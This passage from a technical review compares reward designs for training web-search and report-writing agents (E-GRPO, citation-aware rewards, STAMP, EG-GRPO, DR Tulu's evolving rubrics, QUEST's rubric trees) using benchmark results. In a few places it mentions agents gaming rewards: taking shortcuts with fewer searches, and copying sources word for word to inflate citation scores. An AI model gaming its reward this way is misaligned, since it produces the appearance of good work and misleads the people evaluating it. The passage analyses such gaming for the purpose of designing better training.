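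### Partial credit for wrong answers

E-GRPO deliberately gives this kind of credit. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct-answer reward wastes information because it treats a near miss like a complete failure. Their example question asks for the director of a 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. An agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director has completed most of the steps.

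Programs that generate questions already know the hidden entities but usually throw the list away. Zhao and colleagues keep it, and count how many of the names appear in the agent's reasoning. A correct answer still earns 1, and a wrong one earns

0.3 × (share of entities named / highest share in the group).

An attempt with a wrong answer therefore earns 0.15 if it names half as many entities as the best attempt. This credit depends on a list of the true entities, unlike the credit for wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues tested. But it requires no evidence, since a name counts as soon as the agent mentions it.

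Zhao and colleagues had good reason to expect this to help. When they compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same questions, the correct ones named more of the entities for 1,939 questions and fewer for 487. In their tests, replacing the correct-answer reward with E-GRPO raised the BrowseComp score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 6.3 to 9.3 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 12.3 to 12.9. It also led to fewer tool calls, which they regard as a sign of efficiency. Zhang and colleagues treat the same trend as a sign of shortcuts, so the number of calls means little without a measure of what the agent checked.

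### Later comparisons by other teams

Two later papers, *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), trained agents with the citation-aware reward to compare it with their own methods. Both started from the same 30B model as Zhang and colleagues and, like them, trained with 64,000 tokens and tested with 128,000. However, they generated their own questions and used different examples for imitation. The table shows how much each method changed a 30B model's BrowseComp score compared with a correct-answer reward.

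| Method | In the paper that introduced it | In later papers |
|---|---|---|
| E-GRPO | +0.6 | −0.4 (Zhang and colleagues), −3.0 (Xu and colleagues) |
| Citation-aware reward (C-GRPO) | +5.9 | −0.6 (Xu and colleagues), +0.1 (Luo and colleagues) |
| STAMP | +2.0 | +0.5 (Luo and colleagues) |

Each method did best in the paper that proposed it. This could be partly because researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. On the other benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that the citation-aware reward had mixed results. It raised the 30B model's GAIA score from 42.7 to 47.3 but lowered its score on a newer version of xbench-DeepSearch from 20.1 to 17.6.

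The disappointing BrowseComp result for correct-answer training at 128,000 tokens did not recur either. This training raised the 30B model's score from 11.1 to 18.9 in Xu and colleagues' study and from 9.3 to 10.3 in Luo and colleagues' study. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13.9 to 14.9.

All three started from imitation models weaker than Zhang and colleagues' model, which already scored 20.5. A model that has learned long searches by imitation may lose more when reinforcement learning limits it to 64,000 tokens. Other evidence does support the claim about shortcuts. When Luo and colleagues trained their 4B model with the correct-answer reward, its tool calls fell sharply.

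### Credit for single steps

The later papers also address a weakness shared by the citation-aware and correct-answer rewards. Both give a whole attempt one score, so a wasted search gets the same advantage as the search that found the decisive page. Xu and colleagues found that 83.5% of the steps in correct attempts produced none of the evidence they were looking for, while 7.0% of the steps in wrong attempts produced some.

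Their method, STAMP, keeps the facts from question generation and traces each supported fact back to the step that first turned up a page for it. It then changes that step's advantage slightly. If A is the advantage of the whole attempt, the step gets

A × (1 + c) if A is positive, and A × (1 − c) if A is negative,

where c is at most 0.10. A useful search in a successful attempt gets a little more reinforcement, and a useful search in a failed attempt gets a little less discouragement. A failed attempt can never get a positive advantage, which avoids the problem with rewarding wrong answers.

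Luo and colleagues go further in *EG-GRPO*, published in October 2026. Their program turns each training question into a list of the facts needed to answer it. For a question about a journal article on African literature, the list includes the year a concert tour ended, the continents it visited and the journal that published the article. A judge model finds the first page that supports each fact, and the step that found the page gets a share of the credit. A search that uncovers two new facts out of seven gets 2/7 of the credit.

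A search made at the start of an attempt is hard to compare with one made when most of the facts are known. Luo and colleagues therefore compare steps taken when the agents had already found the same facts. If there are too few such steps, the program compares steps taken after the agents had found the same number of facts, and if those are also too few, it compares all steps on the question. The final advantage is the usual advantage for a correct answer plus half of this step score.

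Averaged over five benchmarks, EG-GRPO beat the correct-answer reward by 5.0 points for the 4B model and 3.6 for the 30B model. The gains on BrowseComp were only 1.3 and 0.8 points. Tool calls still fell during training, but more gradually, and the agents found a growing share of the facts. The judge was somewhat less reliable than in Zhang and colleagues' study. In 91.0% of 67 cases, it agreed with people on whether the evidence supported a fact.

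Liu, Feng and colleagues score a step by how close it gets to the answer. They store the entities and relations behind each question as a graph. An entity d links away from the answer is worth 2^−d, which the agent earns when it first retrieves the entity and again when it first mentions it in its reasoning. The results are hard to interpret. Compared with the correct-answer reward, the method raised the BrowseComp score from 4.3 to 4.9 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 14.9 to 42.8 for the 30B model. The second gain is far larger than the effect of any other change of reward discussed here, so it needs repeating.

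None of these three papers tested whether the agents wrote better reports. Such a test is more important because their methods reward finding evidence more directly than explaining it. Liu, Feng and colleagues note that their method measures distance from a definite answer, so developers cannot apply it directly to open-ended requests.

### From short answers to reports

Zhang and colleagues trained their agents only on short-answer questions, then tested them on writing reports for DeepResearch Bench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports.

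| Model and training | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, imitation only | 37.51 | 34.27 | 28.85 | 46.77 | 43.21 |
| 30B, correct-answer reward | 39.30 | 36.10 | 31.66 | 47.65 | 44.92 |
| 30B, E-GRPO | 36.12 | 32.31 | 27.73 | 45.72 | 42.33 |
| 30B, citation-aware reward | 41.99 | 39.75 | 35.87 | 48.51 | 46.63 |
| 4B, imitation only | 33.81 | 29.57 | 24.23 | 44.05 | 41.02 |
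| 4B, correct-answer reward | 34.79 | 31.29 | 26.79 | 43.81 | 41.58 |
| 4B, E-GRPO | 36.59 | 33.20 | 28.30 | 45.58 | 42.67 |
| 4B, citation-aware reward | 37.51 | 33.88 | 30.01 | 45.72 | 43.82 |

The correct-answer reward raised the 30B model's overall score by 1.8 points, from 37.51 to 39.30, and the citation-aware reward raised it by 4.5, to 41.99. These differences are larger than they look because the benchmark scores each report relative to a reference report. A score of 37.51 means that the agent's report earned about 60% of the reference report's mark, while 39.30 means about 65% and 41.99 about 72%.

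Insight rose more than any other dimension under both rewards and at both model sizes, contrary to the critics' prediction. With the citation-aware reward, the 30B model gained 7.0 points in insight, 5.5 in comprehensiveness, 3.4 in readability and 1.7 in instruction following. Defenders were right to expect a rise, but they would have expected comprehensiveness to gain the most. Insight may have gained the most partly because it started low and had the most room to improve.

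The judge does not see the citations, so the citation-aware reward must have changed something else in the reports. Zhang and colleagues do not report the benchmark's separate measure of citation accuracy, so the reward's effect on citations in reports is unknown.

### How much weight the report scores can bear

The results come from one benchmark with 100 tasks, and the paper gives no margins of error. As a rough guide, if the gap between two agents' scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gap over 100 tasks would have a standard error of 1 point. A gain of 1.8 could then be chance, but a gain of 4.5 would be very unlikely to be. The judge may also be biased in ways that more tasks would not average out. For example, if it gives higher scores to long or confident reports, training that makes reports longer would raise the scores without making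 the reports more useful.

The results are also uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report one trained agent for each combination of model and reward, and a second run with the same settings could give a different result. E-GRPO scored 1.8 points higher than the correct-answer reward on the 4B model but 3.2 points lower on the 30B model. Either the effect of partial credit reverses with model size, or chance can move a report score by several points. Xu and colleagues' search results raise a similar doubt. When they increased the maximum adjustment to a step from 0.10 to 0.15, the BrowseComp score fell from 20.9 to 16.3, a drop more than twice as large as their method's gain.

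The evidence that the citation-aware reward works better than the correct-answer reward is stronger than the evidence that the correct-answer reward alone improves reports. Agents trained with the citation-aware reward scored 2.7 points higher at both model sizes, and they scored higher in all four dimensions. A judge that scores a report highly in one dimension will probably do so in the others, so the four dimensions aren't independent evidence, but two separately trained pairs of agents gave the same result. The correct-answer reward alone produced gains of 1.8 and 1.0 points, and the smaller model got slightly worse at following instructions.

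The comparison also starts after imitation training, and Zhang and colleagues give no report scores for the original Qwen3 models, which had already learned to write long answers. Imitating 832 trajectories that end in a short answer may have damaged that ability, and reinforcement learning may have restored some of it. If so, the two stages together could have improved reports by less than the table suggests, or made them worse.

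The study also did not include an agent trained on reports with the same effort. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, applies a citation reward directly to reports, with a weight of 0.2 compared with 0.5 for a rubric. Without this comparison, the results cannot show whether short-answer training works as well as training on reports.

The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. The agents may have become better at finding sources, as the proxy claim assumes. But the citation-aware reward also trains the explanation at the end of each attempt. In the Kingston example, that explanation is a numbered list of findings with sources, much like a short report, so the agents may have been practicing report writing on questions that needed only a name as the answer. Having one fixed model write reports from the pages each agent collected would help separate these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues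 have released the training code, the questions with their facts, and the models from the imitation and citation-aware stages, so other researchers could run this test.

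## How agents trained on short answers score when they write reports

Zhang and colleagues' experiment included no agent trained to write reports, but other researchers have compared finished agents trained on short answers with finished agents trained to write reports. The agents trained on short answers usually score lower on reports, though some score nearly as well and others fail almost completely. The systems also differ in much more than their training questions.

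### Four report benchmarks

Shao and colleagues compared DR Tulu, which they trained on long-form requests with rubrics as the reward, with a range of other systems. They used DeepResearch Bench and three more benchmarks:

- SQAv2 has 100 questions about the scientific literature. Its score is the average of four measures: how much of a rubric the answer covers, how much of the answer is relevant, how many of the citations support their claims, and how many of the claims have a supporting citation.
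- HealthBench consists of medical conversations, with rubrics written by experts. Harmful advice loses points, so scores can fall below zero.
- ResearchQA has 776 scholarly questions for testing deep research systems, each with its own rubric.

Four of the open agents (Search-R1, ASearcher, WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch) had been trained mainly on short-answer questions. The researchers gave these agents the official prompt from each benchmark and required a full report.

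| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Search-R1-7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, searching freely | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, one fixed search | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
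| OpenAI's deep research agent | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

The two Qwen3-8B rows show the model without training as an agent. In the first, the model has DR Tulu's tools and decides when to search. In the second, a program searches the web once for the original question and gives the model the top ten snippets.

Shao and colleagues conclude that models trained mainly on short-form tasks, such as Search-R1 and ASearcher, perform poorly on reports. But WebExplorer and Tongyi were also trained on short answers, and their average scores are three to five times as high, so something besides the type of question must explain the difference.

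### Why Search-R1 and ASearcher scored so low

The agents start from different models. Search-R1-7B and ASearcher-Web-7B use Qwen2.5-7B, which came out in 2024. WebExplorer uses the newer Qwen3-8B, and Tongyi uses a larger Qwen3 model. Shao and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-7B itself, so short-answer training may have damaged its report writing, or it may have written poor reports before that training.

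The training questions also differ in difficulty. Search-R1 trained on older, easier datasets, including HotpotQA. *AGENTICRAG-R1* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such questions teach agents to make short, formulaic attempts. WebExplorer and Tongyi trained on much harder questions. But difficulty cannot fully explain the scores, because ASearcher's developers filtered older questions to keep those that needed several searches, and it still scored lower than Search-R1.

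The agents also differ in whether they were trained by imitation. WebExplorer and Tongyi first learned to copy long trajectories from stronger models, while Search-R1 and ASearcher-Web-7B were trained with reinforcement learning alone. Imitation may have taught WebExplorer and Tongyi to explain their findings at length, or preserved an existing tendency to do so.

The SQAv2 results suggest that Search-R1 and ASearcher wrote too little. The judge considered 79% of Search-R1's text and 94% of ASearcher's relevant, but their answers covered only 10% and 14% of the rubric, as would happen if they wrote just a few correct sentences.

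Another agent, WebThinker-32B, shows how much short answers can lower scores. Its SQAv2 answers averaged 92 words in its default mode and 4,417 words in its report mode, in which a fixed program organizes the research and writing. Switching to report mode raised its rubric coverage from 37% to 91% and its average score over the four benchmarks from 28.9 to 50.2, with no further training.

An agent that searches well can therefore get a low report score because it answers as if the user wanted a single fact. Three sentences about heat pumps would still serve the homeowner badly, but a developer can correct the habit of answering too briefly much more easily than an inability to do the research.

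### Missing citations

None of the four agents trained on short answers cited its sources, so each scored zero on two of the four SQAv2 measures. Tongyi's score is

(89.5 + 96.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 46.5,

and DR Tulu's is

(92.4 + 98.8 + 90.5 + 71.6) / 4 = 88.3.

Tongyi was only about three points behind on the first two measures, which concern content. The table below shows each system's average recalculated using only the content measures for SQAv2.

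| System | Published average | Average without citation measures |
|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| Search-R1-7B | 14.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, searching freely | 31.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, one fixed search | 36.5 | 46.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 44.4 | 55.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 64.9 | 68.4 |

DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 5.8, so missing citations account for almost two thirds of it.

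Leaving out citations is a real fault in a research report. Shao and colleagues also tested several systems on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, where a clinician needs to trace each claim to its source. They had to exclude every system without traceable citations.

Tongyi's failure to cite sources is probably easy to correct, however. Qwen3-8B, with no agent training, cited its sources when given DR Tulu's prompt to do so, and its citation precision was 54%. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also cited pages, although they trained only on short-answer questions. Tongyi's missing citations may reflect the output format it learned more than its ability to support a claim.

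### Two agents built on the same model

WebExplorer and DR Tulu both start from Qwen3-8B, so their scores roughly show what each kind of training adds. Without the citation measures, Qwen3-8B scores 46.7 when it gets the results of one search. WebExplorer scores 8.4 points higher and DR Tulu 20.7 points higher.

The gains look larger when measured against Qwen3-8B searching freely, which scores only 34.5. WebExplorer is 20.6 points ahead of that baseline, and DR Tulu is 32.9 points ahead. The untrained model seems to use the search tools badly, since letting it search freely lowered its DeepResearch Bench score from 33.3 to 18.2. Some of WebExplorer's larger gain may therefore come from learning to use the tools properly.

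On either calculation, the agent trained on short answers writes better reports than the model it started from, but its gain is only about 40% to 60% of DR Tulu's.

This comparison has several weaknesses. DR Tulu was trained on GPT-5's trajectories, including about 10,000 that ended in long answers, while WebExplorer was trained on those of a different model. DR Tulu could also search the text of scientific papers directly, and it used that tool for 90% of its searches on SQAv2. Shao and colleagues ran WebExplorer and Tongyi with their developers' code but replaced the model that summarizes web pages with Qwen3-8B. DR Tulu used the same summarizer, but the other two agents may depend more on a stronger one.

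On SQAv2, DR Tulu covered slightly more of the rubric than Tongyi while averaging 4.3 tool calls per question, compared with Tongyi's 23. WebExplorer averaged 9.1. The number of searches therefore does not explain DR Tulu's lead. Searching repeatedly may matter less when a search of scientific papers returns relevant passages immediately.

### Which parts of a report suffer

DeepResearch Bench shows where the weaker reports lose points. Its quality score ignores citations, so it is also fairer to agents that don't cite.

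| System | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 46.8 | 45.2 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 39.1 | 34.3 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| QwQ-32B, one fixed search | 38.1 | 34.8 | 47.0 | 44.6 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 33.7 | 28.5 | 45.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, one fixed search | 29.4 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 41.1 |

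Tongyi trails OpenAI's agent by 10.9 points in insight and 7.7 in comprehensiveness, but by only 2.4 in instruction following and 1.7 in readability. For insight, Tongyi received roughly 52% of the reference report's score, and OpenAI's agent received 82%.

Tongyi's reports follow the request and read well, but they contain less material and much less analysis. This seems to support the argument that eliminating candidates does not teach an agent to combine evidence.

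The scores of QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, cast doubt on that explanation. The model was not trained as an agent and received the results of only one search, but it scored within a point of Tongyi in every dimension. Weaker reports may therefore typically fall short in insight and comprehensiveness, however the model that wrote them was trained.

The similarity also counts against the proxy claim. Tongyi had learned to search for long periods, but its DeepResearch Bench reports were about as good as those of QwQ-32B, a general model given ten search snippets. Tongyi did better on HealthBench, scoring 46.2 against QwQ-32B's 24.5, and on ResearchQA, scoring 66.7 against 60.9. The two systems start from different models, so these comparisons don't directly measure the effect of Tongyi's training.

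WebExplorer allows a closer test of the critics' prediction that an agent trained on short answers finds more material without analyzing it much better. It scored higher than Qwen3-8B did after one search, by 5.5 points in instruction following, 4.3 in comprehensiveness, 1.5 in insight and 1.1 in readability. DR Tulu, which started from the same model, gained 17.5 points in insight and 14.8 in comprehensiveness. WebExplorer's results fit the prediction but conflict with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which insight rose the most.

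Small differences between these scores can be due to chance. When Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice on ResearchQA, its two scores on the same question differed by 9.8 points on average. If DeepResearch Bench reports vary as much, the overall scores from two runs of one agent would typically differ by about one point. WebExplorer's gain in insight is barely larger than that. Tongyi's gap to OpenAI's agent is far larger, but part of it could come from differences in how the judge graded the two sets of reports, because Shao and colleagues took the overall score of OpenAI's agent from the benchmark's developers instead of running the agent again.

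### QUEST and Tongyi DeepResearch

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare Tongyi with QUEST-30B, two larger agents that start from the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained QUEST-30B on both factual tasks and reports, using rubrics as the main reward. They ran Tongyi themselves on Mind2Web 2, WideSearch and LiveResearchBench, and used existing scores for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent produces | Tongyi | QUEST-30B |
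|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One short answer | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One short answer | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | One short answer | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | One short answer, from a fixed collection of pages | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| WideSearch | A large set of facts | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Facts that meet several conditions, with citations | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
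| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Tongyi leads on three of the four short-answer benchmarks, and QUEST leads on everything else. Xie and colleagues conclude that an agent's abilities depend on how its developers generated the training data.

WideSearch and Mind2Web 2 fall between short answers and reports. The agent has to collect many facts, but a checker can verify them without judging insight or style, so Tongyi's low scores there cannot be due to how a judge model rates prose. A more likely reason is that short-answer questions train an agent to stop once it has found the one entity that fits, whereas these tasks require a complete set.

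DR Tulu, which was trained on reports, scored 45.5 on DeepResearch Bench but only 1.6 on Mind2Web 2, where Tongyi scored about ten times as high. The kind of training is only one possible reason for this gap, because DR Tulu is a smaller model and its developers limited it to ten tool calls. Still, the result suggests that specialized training can transfer poorly in both directions.

The two report benchmarks do not always rank agents in the same order. OpenResearcher, another open agent, scored five points higher than Tongyi on LiveResearchBench and five points lower on DeepResearch Bench. QUEST-35B, which uses a newer base model, beat QUEST-30B on DeepResearch Bench but scored 5.9 points lower on LiveResearchBench. Tongyi's 17.8-point deficit on LiveResearchBench is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests. LiveResearchBench scores also depend partly on how well sources support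 a report's claims, so missing citations may have lowered Tongyi's score there too.

### What else separates QUEST from Tongyi

Agents built on the same base model still differ in several ways, some of which make Tongyi look worse at research than it is.

Xie and colleagues trained QUEST on trajectories from Tongyi. They had Tongyi attempt their training tasks, then had GPT-5.2 polish its reports and GPT-5-mini insert citations. They kept a trajectory only if its report scored at least 0.475 against a reference report by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which on the benchmark's scale is at least 90% of the reference's mark. With five attempts per task, they kept 4,485 trajectories for 1,958 report tasks, nearly half of the attempts.

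Tongyi itself therefore ran the searches behind QUEST's example reports. Polishing is unlikely to have produced so many good reports if those searches had missed most of the relevant material. Much of Tongyi's weakness may lie in how it writes up what it finds, as defenders of short-answer training would expect. But this evidence is indirect, because Xie and colleagues discarded the attempts that went badly, and GPT-5.2 could have added knowledge that Tongyi never found.

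QUEST also uses another model, GPT-5-mini, to summarize each web page and, whenever the history grows too long, to condense it into a list of trusted, untrusted and uncertain claims. Each uncertain claim is listed with the page to visit or search to run next. In the heat pump example, this list might record that a consumer group contradicts the installer's efficiency figure. GPT-5-mini therefore does much of the weighing of sources. Xie and colleagues do not test Tongyi with the same help, so the gap between the two agents is partly due to GPT-5-mini's help rather than the trained model.

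The scoring also favors QUEST, because its training tasks were scored in much the same way as two of the benchmarks. The rubrics for its training reports start from DeepResearch Bench's four dimensions, and the reward compares each report with a reference using that benchmark's formula. Its factual tasks use a rubric design from Mind2Web 2. This similarity cannot be the only reason for QUEST's advantage, because its lead was even larger on WideSearch and LiveResearchBench, whose scoring its developers did not copy.

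Xie and colleagues give no report scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B before either kind of training, so their results don't show whether Tongyi's training made its reports better or worse. QUEST's higher scores show only that a different training recipe can produce better reports from the same model.

### Human rankings and expert rubrics

Human graders, like judge models, rank Tongyi's reports below those of other systems. Xie and colleagues had four people rank reports by four systems on all 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks, without knowing which system wrote which report. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), OpenAI's system averaged 1.83, Google's 2.09, QUEST 2.29 and Tongyi 3.79. To average 3.79, Tongyi must have come last in at least 79% of the rankings.

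However, QUEST faced strong competition from OpenAI and Google systems that used models from 2026, and Xie and colleagues do not state which size of QUEST they entered. Readers clearly preferred the newer systems, but the rankings do not show that short-answer training was the reason.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap. It tested five systems on research questions from three datasets, using rubrics written by experts. The table gives the average share of the rubric that each system's first report covered.

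| System | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research | 68.7% |
| LangChain's open research program, running on GPT-4.1 models | 58.3% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 57.7% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 57.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 55.4% |

Tongyi was 1.6 points behind DR Tulu and 2.3 behind OpenAI's agent, and its presentation score was above 99% on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues developed none of these agents, so they had less reason than Shao or Xie and their colleagues to favor one of them in the comparison. The gap may also be smaller because they used a coverage rubric, which mostly checks whether a report includes certain points, and Tongyi had done well on the similar measure in SQAv2. Tongyi's largest deficit on DeepResearch Bench was in insight, which Chen and colleagues did not score separately.

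Chen and colleagues also had the agents revise their reports. When feedback pointed out one missing item, both Tongyi and DR Tulu added it about 90% of the time, but Tongyi dropped or weakened 31.5% of the items it had already covered, compared with 23.5% for DR Tulu. When the feedback concerned only formatting, the figures were 23.2% and 14.0%. For example, a homeowner who asked for a table of costs might lose the advice about radiators. The problem isn't limited to agents trained on short answers, since LangChain's program lost 38.6% of covered items when it added a missing one.

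Researchers also disagree about how Tongyi was trained. Shao and colleagues describe it as trained primarily on short-form questions, while Chen and colleagues describe it as trained to write reports, though not citations. Its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, but the trajectories it imitated earlier in training may have included longer answers. If so, its report scores would overstate how well an agent trained only on short-answer questions can write reports.

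### A reported success: AgenticRag-R1

In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported that their agent, AgenticRag-R1, wrote good reports after training only on short-answer questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset. To remove easy questions, they had another system try each one ten times. They kept a question only if that system answered it correctly at least once but in fewer than half of its attempts, and needed more than one search.

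The agent keeps its working notes in a stack, where it can add a plan, a thought or a search result. If a search leads nowhere, it can backtrack by removing recent notes. It can also replace several notes with a summary. Jiang and colleagues compared the agent's DeepResearch Bench reports with those of three other methods, including ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and tool use without further training, and EDR, a multi-agent system for writing business reports.

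| Measure | Basic retrieval | EDR | ReAct | AgenticRag-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report quality | 36.68 | 40.99 | 42.21 | 43.60 |
| Effective citations | 2.93 | 12.28 | 4.69 | 20.42 |
| Citation accuracy | 10.86 | 23.70 | 23.78 | 32.34 |

AgenticRag-R1 scored only 1.4 points higher than ReAct on report quality, a difference that could be chance on 100 tasks. But it had more than four times as many effective citations as ReAct, and its citation accuracy was 8.6 points higher.

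These gains may not have come from the correct-answer reward alone. The agent earned credit when its answer matched the stored one, but a judge model also rewarded useful changes to the notes and searches that returned relevant text. Removing both of these extra rewards lowered the 3-billion-parameter version's average score on short-answer questions from 33.6 to 19.9. Jiang and colleagues did not test report writing with an agent trained without the extra rewards, so it is unclear what improved the citations.

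The scores are also hard to compare with those from other papers. AgenticRag-R1 comes in versions with up to 7 billion parameters, and Jiang and colleagues do not say which models wrote the reports for the other methods. Their ReAct score of 42.21 is higher than Tongyi's 40.6 and more than twice the 18.2 that Qwen3-8B scored when Shao and colleagues let it search freely. Such a large difference suggests that the models, prompts or grading differed.

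Jiang and colleagues also print a sample report by the 7-billion-parameter version, on the future of retrieval-based AI in medicine. The report lists uses, benefits and challenges, and cites one source for each point. It names privacy and bias as concerns and recommends the technology for diagnosis, but it never compares two sources or discusses whether the concerns should limit that use.

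## Rewarding reports directly

Developers turned to short-answer questions because reports are hard to score automatically. DR Tulu and QUEST were trained to write reports anyway, with a judge model scoring each report against a rubric for that request. This training clearly improves reports, but scoring a report this way costs far more than comparing a short answer with a stored one, and the training can go wrong in more ways.

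### How DR Tulu's criteria change during training

A fixed rubric makes a weak reward for two reasons. The model that writes it may not know enough about the subject to list the right facts, and a criterion has no further effect once every attempt meets it. Shao and colleagues therefore revise the criteria throughout training, in four steps:

1. Before training, a program runs a search for most of the requests and gives the top ten results to a language model, which writes the first criteria. These stay in use until training ends.
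2. At each training step, the agent makes eight attempts at a request. A language model reads all eight, including the text their searches returned, along with the existing criteria.
3. That model writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe a strength or a useful fact that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative ones describe a fault.
4. A judge model scores every attempt on every criterion. The program then deletes any added criterion on which all the attempts scored the same, and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those on which scores varied most.

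The judge gives a report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The report's score is

S = Σ wₖJₖ / (sum of the positive weights),

where Jₖ is the judge's score on criterion k and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Faults have negative weights. A report on the heat pump might score as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the annual running cost at current tariffs | 3 | 1 | 3 |
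| Explains why efficiency estimates differ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Says that old radiators may need replacing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies long passages from a source | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The total is 4 and the positive weights add up to 6, so the report scores 0.67. Without the copying it would score 0.83. An agent can raise its citation score by repeating its sources word for word, so Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of a fault that a new criterion can catch.

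To see how the program chooses which added criteria to keep, suppose it has four candidates and, for simplicity, four attempts.

| Added criterion | Scores of the four attempts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the purchase price | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Compares two efficiency estimates | 0, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.41 |
| Names a grant that covers the house | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.43 |
| Copies long passages from a source | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |

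The program deletes the criterion about the purchase price. Deleting it loses nothing under GRPO, because a criterion that every attempt meets adds the same amount to every score and leaves the advantages unchanged. One weakness of the method is that it favors criteria that split the attempts evenly, whether or not a reader would care about the difference.

Only one attempt found the grant, and a rubric written in advance might have left it out. After reading that attempt, the model that writes the criteria can add the grant as a criterion and reward later attempts that find it. This partly answers the objection that a good report may contain something nobody thought to list. The method also makes reports easier to check, because the model has seen the search results from all eight attempts, while each report is based on the results from only one.

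Searching also makes the criteria more specific. Shao and colleagues counted the criteria that name a particular fact a report should contain, rather than a topic it should discuss. These made up 22% of the criteria that a model wrote from memory, 56% of those written after a search, and 52% of those added during training.

### What the training gained

Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised DR Tulu's average score across four report benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. On SQAv2, its citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5%. On DeepResearch Bench, it gained 9.2 points in insight, 7.9 in comprehensiveness, 3.9 in instruction following and 2.9 in readability.

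Insight also rose more than any other dimension in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the agents trained only on short-answer questions. So a large rise in insight doesn't show that an agent trained on report writing. Insight may just be the dimension where weak reports have the most room to improve.

The evolving criteria account for only a small part of DR Tulu's improvement. When Shao and colleagues trained with the initial criteria alone, average scores were up to two points lower, though the gap was still widening. Most of the improvement came from having a rubric at all and from training for a long time. The final run took 4,000 steps, 70 days and about 27,000 GPU hours, compared with 136 for the imitation stage. The agent made about a million attempts in that run, with 32 requests per step and eight attempts at each.

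DR Tulu's score on DeepResearch Bench rose slowly, from 39.0 to 40.1 after 1,000 steps, or about 256,000 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' 30B agent gained 4.5 points on the same benchmark from about 54,000 attempts at short-answer questions with the citation-aware reward. The results aren't directly comparable, because the second agent was larger and each of its attempts could be about four times as long. But they give no reason to think that rewarding reports improves them faster than training on short-answer questions.

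To test whether DR Tulu had simply learned the preferences of a stronger judge, Shao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, judge the reports and write the new criteria. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 points when GPT-4.1 models did both. A much stronger judge therefore helps but is not essential.

### QUEST's rubric trees

Xie and colleagues wanted one kind of reward for both factual tasks and reports. They arrange the criteria in a tree, with simple checks at the ends of the branches and the overall score at the root. For factual tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 researches a trending topic on the web, collects facts to test answers against, builds the tree, and only then writes the question.

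Each check in a factual task passes or fails, and two labels determine how the results combine. If a *critical* check fails, the branch above it fails too. In a *sequential* branch, a failure also cancels the later checks. One training task asks for the two listeria outbreaks that caused deaths in the United States in 2024, with the company and number of deaths for each, then asks which was deadlier. Every check is critical, so one wrong number reduces the score to zero, much as a correct-answer reward would. Another task covers three groups of telecommunications rules, and an agent that gets one group wrong keeps the credit for the others.

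For a report, the first level of the tree always contains the four dimensions of DeepResearch Bench. A model sets their weights and adds specific criteria below them. Insight has the largest weight, 0.34, in a task about Apple's plans for a folding phone, but 0.23 in a guide to investing in a stock index, where comprehensiveness has 0.34.

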